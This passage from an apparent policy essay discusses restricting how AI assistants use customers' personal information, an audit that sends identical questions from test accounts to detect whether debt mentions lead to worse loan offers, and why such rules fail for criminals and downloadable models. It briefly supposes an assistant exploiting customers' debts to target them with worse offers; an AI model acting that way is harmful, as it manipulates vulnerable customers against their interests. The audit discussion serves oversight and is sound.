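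Limiting how an assistant uses personal information is more precise. A company could let its assistant use a customer's debts to explain a payment plan but not to decide which loan to advertise. Outsiders can't check this from a single answer, but an auditor could send the same question from many test accounts, half of which mention debt, and see whether the accounts that mention debt get offers that are worse for the customer. This test would require access to the system and a legal duty on the company to cooperate.

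Such rules work on companies that regulators can inspect and fine. Criminals ignore them, and a developer can't enforce them on a model it has released for download. The developer could limit the model's perspective-taking before release, but nobody has shown how to remove a model's understanding of victims and keep its understanding of pupils and patients. Call-backs, payment checks and refunds protect the target without making any model less useful.
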